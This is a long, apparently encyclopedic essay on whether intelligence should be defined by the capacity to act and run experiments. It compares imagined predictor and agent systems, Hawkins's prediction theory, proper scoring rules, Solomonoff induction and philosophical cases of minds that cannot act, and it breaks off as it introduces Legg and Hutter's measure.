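# Should intelligence be defined by the capacity to act on the world, including running experiments?

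## What is at stake in defining intelligence by action?

Definitions of intelligence in people, animals or machines tend to fall into two families. One defines it as predicting or understanding, which means knowing how things work and what will probably happen next. The other defines it as getting results across many kinds of situation. The choice rarely matters for people, since someone who understands chemistry can usually also carry out experiments. But understanding and acting are separate abilities in machines, and engineers can build a machine that has one without the other. This raises the question of whether a machine that understands a great deal would also act, and in particular whether it would run experiments to find out what it does not yet know.

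In an imaginary case, a reaction goes fast whenever chemists add a nickel salt and a copper salt. Only one of the salts drives it, and nobody knows which, because for years the chemists have poured both from the same premixed bottle. Three AI systems get the question. Ledger reads the old laboratory records and can output only probabilities, which are 60 per cent for nickel and 40 per cent for copper. Compass gives the same probabilities and also names the test most worth running, the reaction with the nickel salt alone. Bench gives the same probabilities, picks the same test, books the laboratory robot and runs it. The reaction hardly proceeds, which points to copper. If such a run identifies the right salt 95 times in 100, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) raises the probability of copper from 40 per cent to about 93 per cent.

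If intelligence is measured by the quality of predictions, the systems are tied, at least until the robot finishes. Bench then moves ahead, but only because it has one more fact. If someone types the result into Ledger and it reasons equally well, its answer moves to 93 per cent too. Bench is far ahead if intelligence is measured by what a system gets done. The same is true under a working definition that Carson Johnston tries out in Western University's *Is Generative Artificial Intelligence Intelligent?*, which treats intelligence as the capacity to carry out functions flexibly and adaptively "via interaction with its environment". Johnston adds that the more functions a system can perform, the more intelligent it is, and Bench performs everything that Ledger does and more.

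*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of two people who both predict rain, only one of whom brings an umbrella. A definition based on prediction alone has to rate them as equally intelligent, and Chen counts that against the definition.

The terms for describing the three systems are less disputed than the verdict on them. Ledger is a predictor, a system whose only output is probabilities for statements or observations. Bench is an agent, a system that selects actions because of the outcomes it expects them to cause. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) break agency into three ingredients, each a matter of degree. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions open to a system through its body, tools, permissions or interface. Bench has a robot and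 a booking system, while Ledger can only print a number. Goal-directedness means favouring some outcomes over others and choosing outputs accordingly.

The last ingredient, a goal, is easy to misjudge. Bengio and colleagues say that a classifier trained only to give the probabilities that fit its data has no preference, but that it would have one if its builders artificially gave one class double weight. In the same way, Ledger has no goal so long as it gives a probability of 60 per cent because the records support that figure. It would acquire one if its makers trained it to favour nickel because they sell it.

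Their definition of intelligence settles the case less clearly than it seems to, because "acquire" is ambiguous. It could favour Bench, since running a test is one way to acquire knowledge. But it could also mean learning from whatever data a system happens to receive, in which case Ledger is as intelligent as Bench.

### Designing, proposing and carrying out

Compass is the difficult case, because naming a test can mean either designing an experiment or proposing one. Designing an experiment means calculating which test would be informative. Given what a system believes about nickel and copper, some tests would separate the two possibilities and others, such as pouring from the premixed bottle again, would not. This ranking is the same whether or not anyone hears of it. Proposing an experiment means advising someone to run it, which affects the world because the chemists read the advice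 and change what they do. Carrying out the experiment means setting up the flask and recording what happens, which takes equipment and permission as well as thought.

Designing a test, proposing one and running one can each occur without the others. A student in an exam can design a good test that no laboratory will ever run. A chatbot can propose a test copied from a textbook without having worked out anything about the reaction being tested. A laboratory robot can run tests without designing any of them.

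Whether Compass is an agent depends on whether it is designing experiments or proposing them. It may answer "which test would best tell nickel from copper?" just as Ledger answers "is it nickel?", by reporting what follows from its beliefs. Or it may choose its advice for what the chemists will do after reading it, which would make it an agent whose only affordance is speech. The advice could be worded identically in both cases. Bengio and colleagues, who want AI for science that explains without pursuing goals, hold that good experimental design does not require human-like agency, but they concede that even a system confined to a sealed computer has some affordances, because its operators read what it writes.

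### Intelligence, competence and power

A system that never runs a test may be unable to tell which test would be informative. It may instead know which test to run but have no robot, or have a robot but no permission to use it. Or it may have the knowledge, the robot and the permission, but no preference for settling a question over leaving it open. Only the first of these is a shortfall in thinking, and an observer who sees only that no test was run cannot tell which explanation is correct.

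It helps to distinguish a capacity, which is what a system would do given the means and a reason, from its exercise, which is what the system actually does. Bengio and colleagues use the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, a near-total paralysis that leaves the mind awake. Such a person may be very intelligent but has, they say, zero affordances. That is slightly overstated, since many patients can still spell out messages by moving their eyes, and so can advise others. Similarly, the person who left the umbrella at home may lack foresight, or may simply not mind getting wet.

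The question of whether intelligence should be defined by the capacity to act is ambiguous, because "capacity" could refer to having a robot or to what the system would do if somebody gave it one.

An online essay, *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence*, criticizes the best-known action-based definition, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The essay argues that this defines competence, which depends on sensors, limbs, processing speed and storage as well as on thought. An agent that loses its legs will achieve fewer goals in many environments, but that doesn't make it less intelligent. The essay makes the same objection to calling companies superintelligent. A company outperforms an individual in many domains, but it also has thousands of people to act through, and that advantage needs to be subtracted before the difference is credited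 to intelligence. Similarly, if Bench's robot is out for repair from noon until four, Bench can do no more than Compass can during those hours, but it would be odd to say that Bench became less intelligent at noon and recovered at four.

A defender of the action-based view can reasonably reply that systems should be compared only when they have the same equipment. Chen does something similar, assuming that the AI systems have human-like perception and movement, on the ground that differences in these are not differences in intelligence. The comparison then measures skill in choosing what to do with that equipment. But Ledger and Bench can no longer be compared as they stand. Somebody would first have to connect Ledger to the robot, and it is not obvious that a system that can only print probabilities could use one.

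The essay defines intelligence more narrowly than most, reserving "understanding" for the models that turn observations into actions and "intelligence" for whatever builds and revises those models. A system whose models already fit its surroundings would then show no intelligence, however well it performed, until something unfamiliar happened. One commenter reasonably objects that "intelligence" is currently an umbrella term for any cognitive capacity, and that tying it to a single one will mislead people. Another commenter separates intelligence from action altogether, arguing that someone with a weak will can be bad at pursuing goals and still be highly intelligent. The same commenter imagines a system that only watches the world and forms very accurate beliefs about it, with neither the ability nor the desire to change anything. The commenter's intuition is that such a system could be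 very intelligent, and many people share it. That is some evidence about how people use the word, but no evidence that anyone could build such a system.

Power should be distinguished from both competence and intelligence. Competence is what a system achieves with its tools, while power is how much it can change. Ten more robots and a larger budget would give Bench more power without changing its judgement. *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence* imagines the extreme case, an agent with direct control over every part of its environment. Such an agent could create any state it wanted without perceiving or working out anything, yet a definition of intelligence that counts only goals achieved would rank it at the top.

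### What a definition can be

If the answer depends on the definition, the kind of definition matters, because different kinds fail in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes several kinds, including descriptive and stipulative definitions. A descriptive definition is supposed to match existing usage, so a conflict with usage is an objection to it. A stipulative definition assigns a meaning and does not have to match earlier usage.

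The three systems can't be ranked just by looking at how people use the word "intelligent", because people apply it to both the scholar and the shrewd operator. Specialists don't agree on a definition either. In a 2018 survey that Chen cites, 56 per cent of respondents agreed with the most popular of nine definitions. Simply stipulating a definition would produce a ranking, but it would be pointless because someone else could choose a definition that ranks the systems differently.

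Most serious proposals are a mixture of the two, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication. It replaces a vague concept with a more exact one that keeps the important uses and lets others go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* lists what Carnap asked of the replacement:

- similarity to the old concept, in the uses that matter;
- exactness;
- fruitfulness, meaning that it helps people to state laws and connect theories;
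- simplicity, once the rest is in place.

Carnap's example is the whale. People once called it a fish, but zoologists found it more useful not to, and the benefit was worth departing from ordinary usage. The ordered pair is a cleaner example from mathematics. Set theorists define the pair ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. Nobody ever meant that by "pair", but the definition guarantees the one thing mathematicians need, which is that two pairs are equal exactly when their first members match and their second members match.

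On Carnap's view, no explication is the correct one, and several can coexist for different purposes. But *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026), which takes Turing's account of computability as the model of a successful explication, warns that formalising a concept often sharpens one use of it "at the expense of others".

Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, applies Carnap's four requirements to defining intelligence, as Chen later does. The requirements exclude some definitions. Chen points out that the time needed to run 100 metres would be exact and simple but hopeless as a definition of intelligence, because it has nothing to do with what anyone meant by the word. Wang likewise sets aside the commercial habit of using "intelligent" to mean "more powerful". But the requirements do not single out one definition, because they conflict with each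 other and, as Wang admits, each researcher weights them subjectively. Wang's own choice is adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a reply to Wang, suggests giving task success a slightly larger role, partly because that is closer to how people apply the word to animals and human experts.

Carnap's treatment of probability suggests another way to resolve the dispute. He concluded that scholars who disagreed about the word were using it for two concepts, the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis and the long-run frequency of an event, and that each needed its own account. Perhaps "intelligence" likewise covers two concepts, understanding and effectiveness. Chen instead combines them, defining intelligence as both predicting accurately and benefiting from the predictions. But Ledger has no goals for a prediction to serve, so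 it seems bound to score badly on benefit whatever it knows, and a single combined score would hide the reason.

### Words and facts

The disagreement may be partly or wholly about the word "intelligence". In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. He retells William James's story of a man circling a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. The man goes round the squirrel if that means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing its front, side and back. Once people make this distinction, they have nothing left to argue about.

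One way to find out what is at stake is to ban the word "intelligent" and see what people still disagree about. In the laboratory, the argument over how to rank Ledger, Compass and Bench would end, because everyone agrees that Ledger gave sound probabilities, Compass picked a good test and Bench ran it.

Even a verbal dispute can have practical consequences. Chalmers notes that the meaning of a word can decide whether someone has broken a law or kept a contract, and a rule about "highly intelligent systems" would cover Ledger on one definition and might miss it on another. Definitions also guide research. Wang points out that a working definition sets a project's goal, so a team that defines intelligence as accurate understanding will build something like Ledger, while a team that defines it as getting results will build Bench.

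Two disagreements remain after the ban. One is whether a system can understand without acting. Ledger has never run an experiment, but its records come from chemists who did. Because the salts came premixed in one bottle, those records have a gap that someone has to fill by pouring the salts separately. People can still disagree about whether a system needs to run its own experiments or can rely on other people's, and about how much it can work out by reasoning further about the records it has.

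The other is whether a system that understands will also act. It might come to favour some outcomes as an unintended by-product of training. Or people might add the parts it needs to act. Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could turn the non-agentic system they propose into an agent, using a program that repeatedly asks it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carries out the answers and feeds the results back in. If that is easy, studying Ledger on its own can only partly predict what will happen once it leaves the laboratory.

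No definition can answer either question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a made-up word, "raimex", defined as a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Raimexes are certain to be rational, but we learn nothing about any actual creature from that. Someone who builds experimenting into the meaning of "intelligence" can be just as certain that every intelligent system experiments, and still not know whether Ledger's successor will book the robot. Likewise, someone who defines intelligence as pure understanding cannot conclude from the definition that a very intelligent machine will not act.

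## What is the case for defining intelligence by prediction or understanding alone?

One argument for leaving action out of the definition is that people can understand things while doing nothing. In *On Intelligence* (2004), Jeff Hawkins and Sandra Blakeslee give the example of someone silently reading a story. The reader understands it whether or not anyone asks questions afterwards, even though an onlooker can't tell whether the reader knows the language. They add that a person can also be intelligent while lying in the dark and thinking. Hawkins concludes that behaviour is "an optional ingredient". He thinks AI researchers went wrong by following Alan Turing, whose 1950 test counts a machine as intelligent if a questioner mistakes its answers for a person's.

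Hawkins also doubts that the right behaviour is enough for intelligence. He accepts the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook to write excellent answers to questions in Chinese. Neither the man nor the book understands the answers. Many defenders of AI reply that the room as a whole understands them, so the argument is weaker support for Hawkins than the example of the silent reader.

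Hawkins argues that understanding something consists in having expectations about it that come true, rather than in behaviour. He reached this view by asking what would happen if a blue coffee cup appeared in his office. He would notice it at once, without going through the contents of the room. He explains this by saying that the brain constantly compares what it senses with what its memories lead it to expect, and that attention goes to the mismatches. Similarly, if someone secretly moved the knob on a front door by an inch, or replaced a hollow door with an oak one, the owner would notice within seconds of coming home. Hawkins argues that the brain can't be checking the door against a stored list of its properties, because the list would be endless and neurons are too slow to search it.

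A later paper by Hawkins and Subutai Ahmad proposes how neurons could do this. Colyer (2017), in *Why neurons have thousands of synapses*, explains that a cell moves part of the way towards firing when 8 to 20 neighbouring synapses on one of its branches become active together. Hawkins and Ahmad treat this state as a prediction that the cell will soon be active. If the expected input arrives, the cells that were ready fire slightly early and inhibit their neighbours, so familiar input activates few cells. Input that no cell predicted activates a whole column of cells. They simulated a network on a stream of random elements and repeated sequences in which no method could have predicted more than half of the elements. The network learned the sequences, and when new ones replaced them, it learned those too. One reader of Colyer's summary objects that real neurons do not learn by the rule the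 model uses. Even if they do, the simulation shows only that something like neurons can predict, not whether intelligence involves anything more than prediction.

The view also fits how people test each other's intelligence. Microsoft's *On Hawkins On Intelligence*, a review by a researcher who had programmed simulated creatures, highlights Hawkins's observation that many IQ questions require a prediction, such as the next number in a series. Colyer quotes Hawkins's summary that "prediction, not behavior, is the proof of intelligence".

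The silent reader and the thinker in the dark show only that an intelligent being need not be acting at the moment, which is compatible with defining intelligence by the *capacity* to act. The reader could still answer questions or recommend the book, and the thinker could get up and turn on the light. To refute the capacity definition, Hawkins would need an example of a being that understands but could not act even if somebody gave it the means.

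### From a moving finger to a model of text

Hawkins's examples involve more action than his definition does. The owner notices the altered door by reaching for the knob and pushing. Hawkins also describes lowering a foot onto a stair that isn't there and feeling under a counter for a cabinet knob. In each case, the brain predicts what a movement will feel like.

Movement became central to Hawkins's later theory. In *Have We Missed Half of What the Neocortex Does?*, a CBMM talk at MIT, he made "allocentric location", meaning location relative to the object perceived rather than to the perceiver's body, the basis of perception. For example, a finger exploring a cup learns its shape by combining what it feels with where on the cup it is. Arango's *Reading Notes*, a summary of Hawkins's 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*, describes the resulting "reference frames" as essential to learning, understanding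 and acting. It also reports Hawkins's conclusion that current approaches to AI will not produce true intelligence because they lack embodied reference frames.

The new theory need not contradict the old definition. It describes how a brain gets its model of a cup, and someone who learned the cup by handling it can still understand it in the dark afterwards. But the theory makes it less straightforward to cite Hawkins in support of calling Ledger intelligent, since Ledger only reads records and prints probabilities. If a system has to move in order to learn, then one that has never acted won't understand very much, even if the definition doesn't require action.

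*What is Intelligence?* (2025), by Google vice-president Blaise Agüera y Arcas, argues that intelligence is the same thing as prediction, not a side effect of it. He describes his conversations in 2021 with LaMDA, a model without a body that Google had trained to predict the next word in a huge amount of internet text. LaMDA could hold an interesting if imperfect conversation and pass many aptitude tests, which nobody had expected from a next-word predictor. Poggio Lab's *Interview Blaise Agüera y Arcas* sums up his thesis as "substrate-independent prediction", meaning that molecules, neurons and chips can all predict. In Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025), he says that brains literally are computers and that most of what they compute is prediction.

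Agüera y Arcas and Hawkins agree about prediction but disagree about Turing. Agüera y Arcas is a functionalist, for whom two functions are the same if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. On this view, an artificial kidney that does everything a kidney does is a kidney, whatever it is made of, and a machine that shows intelligence under every test we can devise is intelligent. Hawkins rejects this use of outward behaviour as the evidence for intelligence. A review by the literary scholar Jane Goodall, *Is AI really 'intelligent'?* (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026), shows how important function is in the book. Agüera y Arcas describes bacteria as predicting events that bear on their survival, and he treats function as the primary indicator of intelligence. Because a bacterium's predictions help it survive, his position is less purely about prediction than the slogan suggests.

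LaMDA is good evidence that training for prediction alone can produce a wide range of abilities, but weaker evidence that intelligence and prediction are identical. The trained model only outputs probabilities for the next word. A separate program picks a word, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The system that impressed Agüera y Arcas included both the model and this program.

### How to score a prediction

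Defining intelligence by prediction has an advantage over definitions that require knowing what a system wants, because anyone can check a prediction against what happens. But the check has to be set up correctly. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shows how an obvious scoring rule goes wrong.

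Suppose the true chance of a blue sky is 0.8 and of a grey one 0.2, and a system reports a probability *q* for blue. The obvious rule pays the system whatever probability it gave to the colour that turns up. Its average pay is then

0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) = 0.2 + 0.6*q*,

which keeps rising until *q* reaches 1. Honesty earns 0.68, while claiming to be certain of blue earns 0.80. (The supplement prints 0.64 for honesty, which leaves out the 0.04 earned on grey days.) A system trained under this rule will learn to claim certainty whenever one answer is more likely than the other.

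The repair is to pay the logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the truth. The average becomes

0.8 ln *q* + 0.2 ln(1 − *q*).

Its slope is 0.8/*q* − 0.2/(1 − *q*), which is zero only at *q* = 0.8, so the system does best by reporting 0.8, the probability it actually assigns.

| Reported chance of blue | Average pay, probability given to the truth | Average pay, logarithm of that probability |
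|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.68 | −0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| 1 | 0.80 | minus infinity |

Logarithmic scores are never above zero, so −0.50 is the best of the three. The penalty in the last row is infinite because the system assigned zero probability to the grey days.

Other rules also reward honesty, including one based on squared errors. The supplement uses logarithms instead because logarithmic scores can be added across questions. If the chance of a blue sky is 0.8, and the chance of dry ground under a blue sky is 0.9, the chance of both is 0.72, and ln 0.72 equals ln 0.8 plus ln 0.9. The total score is therefore the same whether an examiner asks about sky and ground together or one after the other.

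One argument for defining intelligence by prediction is that a judge can rank predictors without first finding out what each of them is trying to achieve. Two systems with the same information will give increasingly similar probabilities as they get better at predicting, because they are approaching the same target. Two excellent generals on opposite sides of a war will not converge in this way, because they want different outcomes.

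The judge still has to choose the questions. A weather service's computer may predict rain better than every human forecaster and be unable to predict anything in chemistry, and the logarithmic score does not determine how much weight questions about rain should get. A definition of *general* intelligence by prediction needs some way to cover every subject at once.

### Prediction and compression

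The mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a method of prediction in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference* (1964). His method treats every hypothesis as a computer program that prints data, and gives a program that is ℓ bits long a weight of 2^(−ℓ). This is the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. Every extra bit halves the weight, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight, but every hypothesis that a computer could run starts with a weight above zero.

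To predict, the method throws out the programs whose output conflicts with the data so far and adds up the weights of the rest. If *x* is the string of zeros and ones seen up to now, its total weight is

M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*)), summed over the programs *p* whose output begins with *x*,

and the probability that the next digit is 1 is M(*x*1)/M(*x*), where *x*1 is the old string with a 1 added.

Suppose the string so far is 0101…01, twenty digits long. Suppose also that the program "repeat 01 forever" takes 10 bits to write, and that "write 01 ten times, then write only ones" takes 17, because it has to specify when to switch. Both programs fit the digits so far, but the first gets 2^7, or 128, times as much weight because it is 7 bits shorter. If these were the only two programs left, the next digit would be 0 with probability 128/129, a little over 99 per cent. The second program would keep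 the remaining weight, and if the next digit were 1, the first would be ruled out and the second would get all the weight.

Solomonoff's predictor can learn to predict data from any computable process, including one that involves chance, almost as well as someone who knew the process from the start. If the shortest description of the process is *K* bits long, the sum gives it a weight of about 2^(−*K*), so M gives the data at least about 2^(−*K*) times the probability that the process itself gives them. The predictor's total logarithmic loss therefore exceeds that of someone who knew the process by at most about *K* bits. This bound holds however long the data run on, so the extra loss per prediction must eventually become negligible.

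The same logarithms connect prediction with compression. An efficient code uses −log₂ *q* bits for an event to which it gives probability *q*, so likely events get short codewords. A plain record of a thousand days of blue and grey skies takes 1,000 bits, one per day. A code based on the honest forecast of 0.8 needs about 722 bits on average, and one based on the overconfident 0.9 needs about 786. A code based on certainty that every day will be blue has no codeword for grey, so it fails on the first grey day. Apart from the choice of units, the logarithmic score is the length of the compressed file with the sign reversed, so predicting data better means compressing them further.

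Compression gives the vague word "understanding" some content. Someone who has memorised the digits 0101…01 needs more storage as the string grows, while someone who has seen the pattern needs almost none. A system that compresses the records of every science very well must have found many such patterns.

However, no computer can carry out Solomonoff's sum exactly, because some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general procedure can identify them all. The weights also depend on the programming language, although switching languages changes the guarantee only by a fixed number of bits.

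A more serious difficulty for the definition is that the guarantee covers only the data the predictor will actually receive. The chemists in the earlier example always poured nickel and copper from one premixed bottle, so the rule "the reaction goes fast when the mixture goes in" predicts their records perfectly. Adding which salt speeds up the reaction would make the description longer without improving the predictions, so a flawless predictor of those records could lack the one fact the chemists want. Whether more watching could ever supply such facts is a separate question, but predicting the records perfectly is evidently not the same as understanding the reaction. If prediction is to stand for understanding, it has to include predictions about what *would* happen if someone poured the salts separately.

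### Minds that do not behave

Philosophers have tried to describe the being that Hawkins's argument needs, one that thinks but cannot act. Hilary Putnam gave a partial example in a 1960s paper, *Brains and Behavior*. He imagined "super-spartans", who feel pain but have trained themselves never to wince or cry out, and "super-super-spartans", who also won't admit that they know what pain is. He used them to argue against the theory that being in pain just means behaving, or tending to behave, in certain ways.

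The story applies only imperfectly to intelligence. A super-super-spartan is able to scream but has reasons not to. One could imagine a community of brilliant chemists who conceal everything they know, but they would be choosing their behaviour with great care, and a defender of the action-based view could argue that this concealment is itself skilled action.

The Weather Watchers in Galen Strawson's *Mental Reality* (1994) are intelligent creatures that also lack the ability to act. They are rooted to the surface of their planet and have no muscles or anything else to act with, but they have sensations, beliefs, hopes and desires about the local weather. Strawson stipulates that they do not even have a disposition to behave. A Weather Watcher may hope for sunshine all morning without being disposed to do anything to bring it about.

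Unlike the silent reader, a Weather Watcher lacks even an unused capacity to act. Giving it arms would not enable it to act, because nothing in it connects wanting with moving. If Strawson's description makes sense, then understanding does not logically require even the capacity to act on the outside world. Most people seem to think it does make sense, but some philosophers hold that beliefs and desires consist partly in what they would lead someone to do, and they will say that such creatures are impossible. It is also hard to see how Weather Watchers could have evolved, since their thoughts never helped them survive, but this makes them unlikely to exist without making the concept incoherent.

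Even the Weather Watchers may do something like acting. The supplement by Yudkowsky and Soares counts choosing which thoughts to think, and in what order, as a form of steering, because it involves picking a means to an end. A Weather Watcher does this when it stops daydreaming to work out whether the cloud in the west will bring rain. If such inner choices count as actions, hardly any thinker is passive. But then the action-based definition is very easy to meet, and it no longer gives any reason to expect an intelligent system to run physical experiments.

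David Chalmers addresses sensing rather than acting. In his 2023 address *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, he argues that there could be "pure thinkers", beings that think without any capacity to sense. Such a being could presumably still do mathematics. Chalmers concludes that a lack of senses does not rule out thought in language models.

Pure thinkers support the case for Ledger but are a problem for Hawkins's definition of intelligence as anticipating what the senses will report. A mind with no senses has no sensory input to anticipate, so by this definition a pure mathematician without senses would have no intelligence. The definition works only if "prediction" also covers assigning probabilities to statements, such as the statement that a certain equation has a solution. But then "understanding" seems the better word for what the pure thinker has, and correct predictions are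 one sign of it.

### Patients who cannot show what they understand

After a severe brain injury, some patients make no visible response to doctors' instructions. In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (2024), Bodien and colleagues examined 353 adults with disorders of consciousness at six centres. Clinicians tested each patient at the bedside with a standard scale. The researchers then used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp, or both. During the recordings, they asked patients to do tasks such as imagining playing tennis or opening and closing a hand, with rest periods in between. They counted a patient as following the instructions if the patient's brain activity repeatedly matched them.

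At the bedside, 241 of the patients showed no response to commands, but 60 of them (25 per cent) followed instructions in the recordings. The test probably missed many other unresponsive patients who understood what they heard, because it found the expected brain activity in only 43 (38 per cent) of the 112 patients who did respond visibly to commands. The patients came from specialised research centres, so 25 per cent is a poor estimate for hospitals in general.

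Doctors who judged these 60 people by their behaviour would have been badly wrong about them. To that extent, the study supports Hawkins. But someone who defines intelligence by the capacity to act has two replies.

One reply is that the patients, like people with locked-in syndrome, keep a capacity that their injuries prevent them from using. This seems right for many of them. A patient who imagines moving a hand on request would presumably move it if surgeons could repair the damaged pathway, just as Bench would run its test again once the robot was repaired. The scans therefore refute a definition of intelligence based on visible behaviour, but not one based on the capacity to act.

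The other reply, that the patients do act through the scanner, also has some force. Answering questions this way is conversation, and so a kind of action. In an earlier study, *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness* (2010), Monti and colleagues asked a patient to imagine one activity for "yes" and another for "no". His scans matched the correct answer to five of six questions about his life, although nobody could communicate with him at the bedside.

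But the second reply depends on the first. The patient surely understood language on the day before the scan, when there was no machine to act through. If understanding depended on having one, moving the scanner to another ward would make the patient less intelligent. The scanner much more plausibly revealed an understanding that was already there. The defender then has to say that the patient had a capacity to act all along, which is the first reply.

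The study also supports Hawkins only in part. To pass, a patient has to understand the instruction, decide to comply, and keep imagining until told to stop. Someone who understood every word but could not sustain the effort would fail. The recordings detect understanding only in people who can still do something voluntarily with their minds, so the Weather Watchers remain the only example of understanding without any agency.

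### What an unused prediction lacks

The remaining objection is that even if a system could understand without acting, understanding alone would not make it intelligent. Chen used the example of the umbrella left at home to make this point. Chen also points out that if prediction were all there is to intelligence, weather and earthquake forecasting systems would be intelligent, and thinks most people would deny that they are.

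The forecasting example is a weaker objection to defining intelligence by prediction than it looks. A defender of that definition can say that earthquake systems are unintelligent because they predict only one kind of event. Solomonoff's predictor forecasts anything a computer could generate, and it is not obvious that people would refuse to call it intelligent.

Predictors that never act also raise a practical worry, because predicting well can require action. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in their supplement that a good forecast of some part of the physical world may require a new theory, which may require someone to build an apparatus and order stronger magnets halfway through. The reviewer of Hawkins on Microsoft's site met a small version of the problem with simulated creatures that learned to predict sequences of events. Their learning mechanism could not work without a "Creativity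 Drive" that made them test their own hypotheses. Both points concern how a system comes to predict well. They are reasons to expect that agents, perhaps human ones, will often have helped produce good predictors, but they don't show that predicting and acting are the same ability.

*Intelligent Behaviour as Adaptive Control Guided by Accurate Prediction* (2025), by philosophers at Radboud and Lund universities, treats action as part of prediction. It counts a living thing's predictions as accurate partly because they are useful for what it does next. A crow that hides food under leaves in a forest has to find another hiding place when it moves to a riverbed, and its intelligence lies in adapting the general strategy to the new surroundings. The paper offers this as an account of *biological* intelligence and uses it to distinguish animals from AI systems. It works less well as a general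 definition, because it would make a rain forecast less accurate when nobody could use it.

Chen's "Extended Predictive Hypothesis" treats accuracy and benefit as separate requirements and demands both. The benefit has to come *through* the prediction, which excludes luck. Chen calls the ability to benefit "gainability" and divides it into thinking of available actions and judging how good the resulting states would be. The crow in Aesop's fable does all of this when it thinks of dropping pebbles into a pitcher, foresees that the water will rise, and wants the drink.

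Chen reports an objection from Tjøstheim and Stephens that whether something counts as a benefit depends on who is observing. An animal that licks its wound looks clever to someone who thinks licking helps and foolish to someone who thinks it causes infection. Chen replies that judgements of intelligence have always depended partly on beliefs and desires. That may be so, but accepting it means giving up the main attraction of the predictive view, which was that a judge could score a system without knowing its goals.

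Chen also says that a subject who thinks of many possible actions can be highly intelligent even if its predictions are poor, because its gainability is high. If high gainability can make up for poor predictions, then an excellent predictor with no gainability would seem to be highly intelligent too.

Chen's proposal also does not quite capture the complaint that an unused prediction does nothing. Suppose a computer predicts a storm, and the forecast saves a fishing fleet by keeping it in port. Chen allows an intelligent subject to benefit by helping others, as a parent may, but only if the subject values them. The computer values nothing, so by Chen's standard its forecast shows no more intelligence than it would if nobody had read it.

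## What is the case for defining intelligence by what a system can do?

The psychologist David Wechsler included action in his definition of intelligence. Lancaster University's *Intelligence* reports that his 1958 book defined it as a person's overall capacity to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with the environment. Ledger, the imaginary system that reads laboratory records and prints probabilities, may think rationally, but it doesn't act purposefully or deal with its environment.

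Wechsler deliberately defined intelligence to include more than reasoning. Pearson, a publisher of his tests, says in *David Wechsler, PhD* that he saw intelligence as an effect rather than a cause, and held that personality contributes to its development. On this view, a brilliant reasoner who gives up at the first setback may be less intelligent than a persistent one.

Wechsler's tests covered less than his definition. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists vocabulary, arithmetic, picture completion and object assembly among the parts of the adult test. An examiner hands over each task and explains what to do, so the person taking the test doesn't have to notice a problem, decide that it matters and find its cause.

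### Knowing by doing

The philosopher John Dewey had attacked the separation of knowing from doing three decades earlier, in *The Quest for Certainty* (1929). Its opening chapter, reproduced in the Gifford Archives, links the high standing of pure thought to a search for absolute certainty, which practical work can't provide because any plan may go wrong.

Dewey criticized what he called the spectator theory of knowledge. *John Dewey and the Spectator Theory of Knowledge* (1986), a dissertation, describes this as the habit of modelling all knowing on vision. A spectator looks at a thing without changing it. Hauptli (2014), in *Lecture Supplement on Chapters 9, 4 and 10 of John Dewey's The Quest for Certainty*, gives an extreme version of this spectator that goes back to Laplace, a calculator of unlimited capacity that could predict the course of the universe from the laws of nature and the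 starting positions of all the particles. Dewey's knower, by contrast, makes judgements, discovers facts and acts in the world. For example, a chemist who wants to identify a powder will heat it, dissolve it and add acid.

This describes well how chemists learned most of what they know, but it is less convincing about who has the knowledge afterwards. A student who reads the chemist's notebook knows that the powder fizzes in acid without having poured any, and Ledger seems to know it too. Astronomy is also a problem for Dewey, because astronomers can't manipulate the stars they study. He answered that they can vary the conditions under which they observe. But if that is enough, a system that could only choose where to point a telescope would count as acting.

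In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle criticised the idea that doing something intelligently means first thinking out how to do it. Thinking can itself be done well or badly, as when a chess player considers the wrong moves. If an act were intelligent only because intelligent thinking came before it, that thinking would need earlier thinking to make it intelligent, and nobody could ever begin. So people must sometimes act intelligently without first working out how. Ryle pointed out that a witty person may make excellent jokes without being able to state any rules for making them.

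Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in *Knowing How* (2001) that people can use what they know without a separate act of considering it, which would stop the regress. Even if Ryle is right, his argument leaves room for Ledger to be intelligent. He counted theorising as one practice among others, so weighing the evidence in a set of records is something a system can do well or badly. His argument does rule out the view that intelligence consists in merely possessing true statements. Legg and Hutter make a similar point about a 1921 definition, "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed", when they ask whether a library would be intelligent.

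### Adding up success in every environment

Legg and Hutter looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence, including Wechsler's, have in common. They found that the definitions describe an individual achieving some kind of success in an environment that the individual doesn't fully know. They used these shared features to define intelligence as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned that definition into a formula.

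An agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent can be any rule for choosing the next action from the history so far. Its score in one environment is the total reward it can expect to collect, and Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which that total never exceeds 1. The measure then adds up the scores over every environment that a computer could simulate:

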